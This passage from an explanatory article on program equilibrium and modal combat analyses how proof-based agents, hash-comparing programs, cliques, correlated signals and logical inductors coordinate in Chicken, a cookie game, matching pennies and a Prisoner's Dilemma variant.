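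This construction covers only the tie in Chicken. In the 2026 interview, Oesterheld thought it was still unclear whether simulation by two players with private randomness can support every efficient outcome that both prefer to the threat point. He also expected that a full folk theorem could hold for proof-based programs with shared randomness, probably by using the random stop from simulation, but he knew of no paper that proves it.

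## Copies that need to make opposite moves

Two exact copies do best in Chicken when both swerve. With the payoffs used so far, they lose nothing on average by doing so. *Modal Chicken* describes Chicken as a game in which both players benefit from making different moves, but here a driver who wins alone gains exactly what the other loses. But in some related games, two copies get nothing because they cannot make different moves.

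### Why the same rule leads to the same move

Two modal agents that follow the same rule make the same move against each other even if they share no code. Let p be the statement that the first swerves against the second, and q the statement that the second swerves against the first. If φ stands for their rule, then

p ↔ φ(q) and q ↔ φ(p).

Substituting each into the other gives p ↔ φ(φ(p)) and q ↔ φ(φ(q)), so p and q both solve the equation r ↔ φ(φ(r)). Every r on the right-hand side is inside a □. By a theorem of provability logic that Barasz and colleagues use, all solutions of such an equation are provably equivalent. PA therefore proves that p and q are equivalent, so the two agents make the same move.

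Reasoning through the stages gives the same result, and it also covers rules that check how the opponent treats third parties. Both agents make the same move at stage 0, so each faces an opponent with the same record at stage 1. They therefore make the same move again, and this repeats at every later stage.

Without the □, the agents could make different moves. The rule "swerve if and only if the other goes straight" gives p ↔ ¬q and q ↔ ¬p. These equations have two solutions, one where only the first driver swerves and one where only the second does, and the rule doesn't determine which holds. With the □, there is only one solution. Swapping the two agents must leave it unchanged, so both make the same move.

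In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players benefit from being alike. Barasz and colleagues quote an old argument that two fully rational players in the same situation will reach the same answer, as two good students do when given the same sum. If so, each should cooperate, because the other will too. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality", and it works only if the players do well by making the same move.

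### A game played for cookies

A forum discussion of Chicken uses a game in which players earn cookies only by making different moves. With the moves renamed, the payoffs are:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Go straight** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

This isn't strictly Chicken, because it is as bad for both players to swerve as to crash. But the bargaining problem is similar, since each player wants the other to accept the smaller share. Two copies of any deterministic program, including FairBot and CarefulBot, get nothing.

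If each copy flips its own fair coin to decide whether to go straight or swerve, their moves differ half the time, and each averages a payoff of 0.75. This is the most that copies can get by randomising independently, because if each goes straight with probability p, each averages 3p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2.

Coin flipping isn't stable, because a player who always goes straight averages 1 against a coin flipper. A coin flipper could recognise other coin flippers and punish everyone else by going straight, but an outsider could still get 1 by swerving. Going straight with probability 2/3 is a better punishment, because it holds an outsider to an average of 2/3 whatever it does.

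**Comparing hashes.** A hash function turns a text into a number that looks random, and changing one character usually changes the number completely. In this proposal, each player adds a random comment to their program, and each program computes the hashes of both programs' texts. If the two hashes add up to an odd number, the program with the higher hash goes straight. If the sum is even, the program with the lower hash goes straight. Two such programs always make different moves, and each gets an average payoff of 1.5.

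A commenter asked why the programs shouldn't simply flip a coin. Neither program can see the result of a coin the other flips during the match, but both can read a random comment placed in the code beforehand.

The odd-or-even rule prevents cheating. Without it, a player could keep trying comments until one gave a very high hash. With it, any hash a player chooses wins against about half of the hashes the opponent might have. An opponent can still work out the hash program's move and make the opposite one, but it averages only 1.5 by doing so. Two hash programs are therefore in equilibrium, assuming that the hashes behave like random numbers. The proposal gives the payoffs in the first column below, and the second column applies the same moves to ordinary Chicken:

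| Opponent | Hash program's average in cookies | Its average in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Another hash program | 1.5 | 0 |
| Always goes straight | 0.5 | −5.5 |
| Always swerves | 1 | +0.5 |
| Flips a coin | 0.75 | −2.5 |
| Predicts the move and makes the best reply | 1.5 | 0 |

Both players must use the same method for choosing the winner. If one program instead added the hashes and looked up the digit of π at that position, it would agree with the original program only by chance, so each would average 0.75 cookies, or −2.5 in Chicken.

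**Recognising a clique and using roles.** Another proposal adapts CliqueBot by having each player flip a coin to decide whether to submit version 0 or version 1. The match then labels the players 0 and 1. Each program adds the two version numbers and its own label, then goes straight if the sum is odd and swerves if it is even. The labels differ by 1, so exactly one sum is odd. Each player's average payoff is 1.5, and neither can gain an advantage by choosing a version, because the other player's version is random.

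The programs need the labels because without them both would calculate the same sum and make the same move. The coin flips only make the arrangement fair, since a simple rule that player 0 goes straight would also earn 3 cookies in every match.

Members of the clique go straight when they face any program outside it, so an outsider gets at most 1 and the arrangement is stable. But there are infinitely many possible cliques, and players who choose different ones both go straight. The commenter who proposed this calls choosing a clique another coordination game, though an easier one. Neither player minds which clique they use, so a single message from one to the other is enough to settle the choice.

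### What modal agents can use instead

Modal agents cannot compare hashes, because they respond only to behaviour. Adding a comment to NerveBot's code changes its hash but not its behaviour, so the hash program might swerve against one version and crash with the other, which no modal agent can do.

Roles help because they let one program follow a different rule in each role. If the first player follows φ and the second follows ψ, the equations become p ↔ φ(q) and q ↔ ψ(p). Exchanging the players no longer gives the same equations, so the players can make different moves in the unique solution. In the simplest case, the first player always goes straight and the second always swerves.

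Biologists call a difference like this an uncorrelated asymmetry, a term John Maynard Smith introduced. If two drivers meet on a narrow road, for example, the order in which they arrived doesn't change the payoffs, but they can use it to decide who waits. They still need a shared convention, which could be either "first to arrive goes first" or "first to arrive waits."

Agents without roles can also differ in the strength of their proof systems. Suppose two players submit CarefulBots that search in PA+n, and each player picks n at random from 1 to 10. The bot with the larger n wins, so in the cookie game each player averages 1.35 and gets nothing only when the numbers match. Unlike a comment, n affects the program's behaviour, so other modal agents can respond to it. As in Chicken, though, a player can gain by always choosing a large n.

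### Correlated equilibrium

A trusted third party could tell each player what to do. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) describes an arrangement in which a chance event determines the move suggested to each player, who may not learn what was suggested to the other. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by ignoring their suggestion while the other follows theirs.

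Aumann's example is a version of Chicken:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Go straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and gets an average payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67. Suppose instead that someone draws one of three equally likely cards with instructions for the drivers: both swerve, only the first goes straight, or only the second goes straight.

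A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, and gets 7 by obeying or 6 by swerving. A driver told to swerve doesn't know which of two cards came up, so the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Swerving averages (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and going straight averages (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both drivers therefore do best by obeying, and each averages (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. No lottery over the three ordinary equilibria gives both drivers an average of 5.

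The drivers can get slightly more, an average of 5.25, if the card telling both to swerve comes up half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. If the card telling both to swerve came up any more often, a driver told to swerve would do better by going straight.

With the payoffs used elsewhere for Chicken, a shared signal can tell both drivers to swerve at most nine times in eleven.

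In Aumann's version, two FairBots do better than drivers who follow any of these signals. Both FairBots always swerve and get 6 each, and their tie is still stable. Drivers in a correlated equilibrium have no threat to enforce a tie, so every suggestion has to be worth following on its own.

In the cookie game, FairBots get nothing, but if a random signal chooses who goes straight, each player gets 1.5 on average. The signal must give each player a separate instruction, because two copies without roles that see only the same coin flip will respond in the same way.

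Aumann proves that players who have the same prior beliefs, and whose rationality is common knowledge, will play a correlated equilibrium. Each player makes a definite move, and the probabilities describe the other players' uncertainty about it. Similarly, two hash programs are deterministic once the players have chosen their comments.

### Sending a signal through the stages

The forum post that extended modal combat to any finite game shows that modal agents can coordinate without an outside signal. The players can achieve any joint probability distribution over their moves while choosing their agents independently. One player chooses at random from agents whose behaviour at the early stages encodes instructions for the others, and the other players submit agents that read these instructions.

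For Aumann's example, stage 0 is enough. The second player submits a reader that swerves if PA proves "if PA is inconsistent, the opponent swerves". From stage 1 on, the reader finds that proof exactly when its opponent swerved at stage 0. The first player can send each of the three cards with a program that has already come up in other matches:

| First player's program | At stage 0 | Its actual move | Reader's move | Payoffs |
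|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwerveBot | swerves | swerves | swerves | 6, 6 |
| Swerves unless PA is inconsistent | straight | swerves | straight | 2, 7 |
| Swerves only if PA is inconsistent | swerves | straight | swerves | 7, 2 |

If the first player chooses each program one time in three, both players average 5. This isn't stable, because the first player in effect draws the card, and could get 7 by always submitting the third program.

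### Matching pennies and endless outguessing

The post's proof that matching pennies has no equilibrium in ordinary modal combat relies on the fact that any modal agent's move eventually settles, whatever its opponent does:

1. Consider a program that responds at each stage to its opponent's move at the previous stage, making the move that would have beaten it. Once the opponent settles, this program wins.
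2. It isn't a modal agent, because it might keep changing its move forever. But for any finite set of modal opponents, there is a stage N by which all of them have settled. A version that stops updating after stage N is a modal agent, and it beats them all.
3. There are only countably many modal agents, so a player who chooses at random must choose from some finite set with probability as close to 1 as we like. The other player can beat everything in that set.
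4. Each player can therefore respond to any strategy of the other by winning almost every time. Both cannot do this at once, so there is no equilibrium.

Chicken has equilibria, but the construction still applies. For any finite set of modal agents, some agent makes the opposite move to each of them. It never crashes with them, but it also never ties, so it gets −1 against FairBot.

The agent can no longer make the opposite move against an exact copy of itself. If both copies swerve at stage 0, they switch moves together at each later stage until they stop updating. They tie if N is odd and crash if N is even.

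### Taking turns without a referee

The post also considers a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and mutual defection gives each 1. Two PrudentBots get 2 each. If each player independently chooses at random between always cooperating and always defecting, they can average up to about 3.29 each. They would average 5 each if they could jointly pick at random which player exploits the other.

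No outside signal can make this stable, because a player told to cooperate while the other defects gains by defecting instead. Aumann makes the same point about a similar Prisoner's Dilemma.

The post's first attempt with modal agents gives each player two agents, and the pair that meets determines who exploits whom. It fails because DefectBot exploits both of the other player's agents. In the improved version, each player chooses from an infinite sequence of agents. Later agents let an opponent exploit them only if earlier agents of the other kind would exploit that opponent. Nothing exploits DefectBot, so every agent except those at the start of the sequence defects against it. With the post's probabilities, DefectBot averages 1.9. The post proves that no other modal agent averages more than 5, so the arrangement is an equilibrium.

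The series has to be endless. If there were a limit on how many levels of simpler agents a player's agents could use in their tests, the other player could identify the most complex of those agents by its behaviour and refuse to be exploited by it. The post shows that under any such limit, neither player can average more than 2 in equilibrium.

The cookie game doesn't need this complexity, because a player who gives way gets 1 and would get nothing by refusing. We can make a modal version of the clique with labels:

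1. Each player has two agents. An agent's number is 0 if it swerves at stage 0 and 1 if it goes straight.
2. From stage 1 on, each agent reads the other's number as the reader does above. The first player's agent goes straight if the numbers differ, and the second player's goes straight if they match.
3. Each player flips a coin to choose an agent. The agents always make different moves, so each player averages 1.5.

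Suppose the second player submits some other modal agent. That agent makes the same move at stage 0 against every opponent, so its number is fixed. The first player's two agents therefore make opposite moves against it. The second player gets at most 2 against the one that swerves and 1 against the one that goes straight, which averages 1.5. The same argument applies to the first player, so the arrangement is an equilibrium among modal agents. It also works in Chicken, where each player averages 0.

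A program that reads its opponent's text could do better. It could recognise which of the two agents it faced, give that agent the number that makes it swerve, and go straight every time.

The post ends with two questions about agents that can randomise their moves. One is whether every game has an equilibrium that no change could improve for all players. Chicken has such an equilibrium, since two FairBots reach the highest total payoff. In the cookie game, one player can always go straight while the other always swerves.

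On the other question, the cookie game seems to show that, for agents of limited complexity, choosing agents at random can produce equilibrium payoffs that players cannot get in any equilibrium where each uses one fixed agent. To average 1.5 each, the players must always make different moves. Fixed agents can do this only if one always goes straight and the other always swerves, which gives payoffs of 2 and 1. The argument for the coin-flipping agents still holds if the replacement agent can randomise, because its probabilities at stage 0 are also the same against every opponent.

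The first question was posed in the hope that it would help show whether modal combat is a good model of coordination or works well only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The post describes it as plausible that a good equilibrium always exists but sometimes requires agents of unlimited complexity, and reaches no conclusion about what that would mean.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

The commenter who thought modal combat was falling out of use preferred logical inductors, an idea from 2016. A logical inductor's probabilities are like prices in a market where simple programs trade on mathematical statements. The inductor sets the prices so that no program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. It can give a statement about its own behaviour a probability between 0 and 1, even if it cannot prove or disprove the statement.

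*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* argues that when inductors of similar strength play the same game repeatedly, they converge to correlated equilibria of the single game, as other players do if they learn from their opponents' past moves. The proof assumes that an inductor's own move eventually gives it no information about what its opponent will do.

This assumption fails if one inductor is strong enough to predict the other. It also looks doubtful for copies, because each copy's own move is excellent evidence about its opponent's. A commenter on the post asked whether anyone had proved the assumption in a non-trivial case, such as one with perfectly symmetric players.

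In the post's example from Chicken, the first inductor starts with a wealthy trader that makes swerving look bad on even-numbered days, and the second starts with a similar trader for odd-numbered days. Each inductor learns which days the other goes straight and swerves on those days. The pattern probably continues after the traders run out of money, because an inductor that goes straight on the wrong day crashes.

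The two inductors then take turns winning, so each averages 0 in Chicken and would average 1.5 in the cookie game. This is a correlated equilibrium of the single game and a Nash equilibrium of the endlessly repeated one. The post describes the example as contrived and unproven. The inductors can take turns only because they start with different traders, so two exact copies with the same inputs and no random choices would still make the same move every day.

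abramdemski (2018), in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games*, also discusses agents that use logical induction to make decisions. They can predict each other by looking at what similar agents do in similar situations, which makes even a single game resemble a repeated one. According to *Logical Time*, these agents "more or less" converge to correlated equilibria. But each considers only the payoff from its current decision, and paradoxically gets a worse result even for that decision. The post thinks that a related approach, asymptotic decision theory, does better, but it reports no good game-theoretic results from that approach so far.

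Logical inductors are also far too slow to run, and the results about them describe what happens after very many rounds. Modal combat gives an exact outcome for a single match, so it suits Chicken better if the first crash ends the game.
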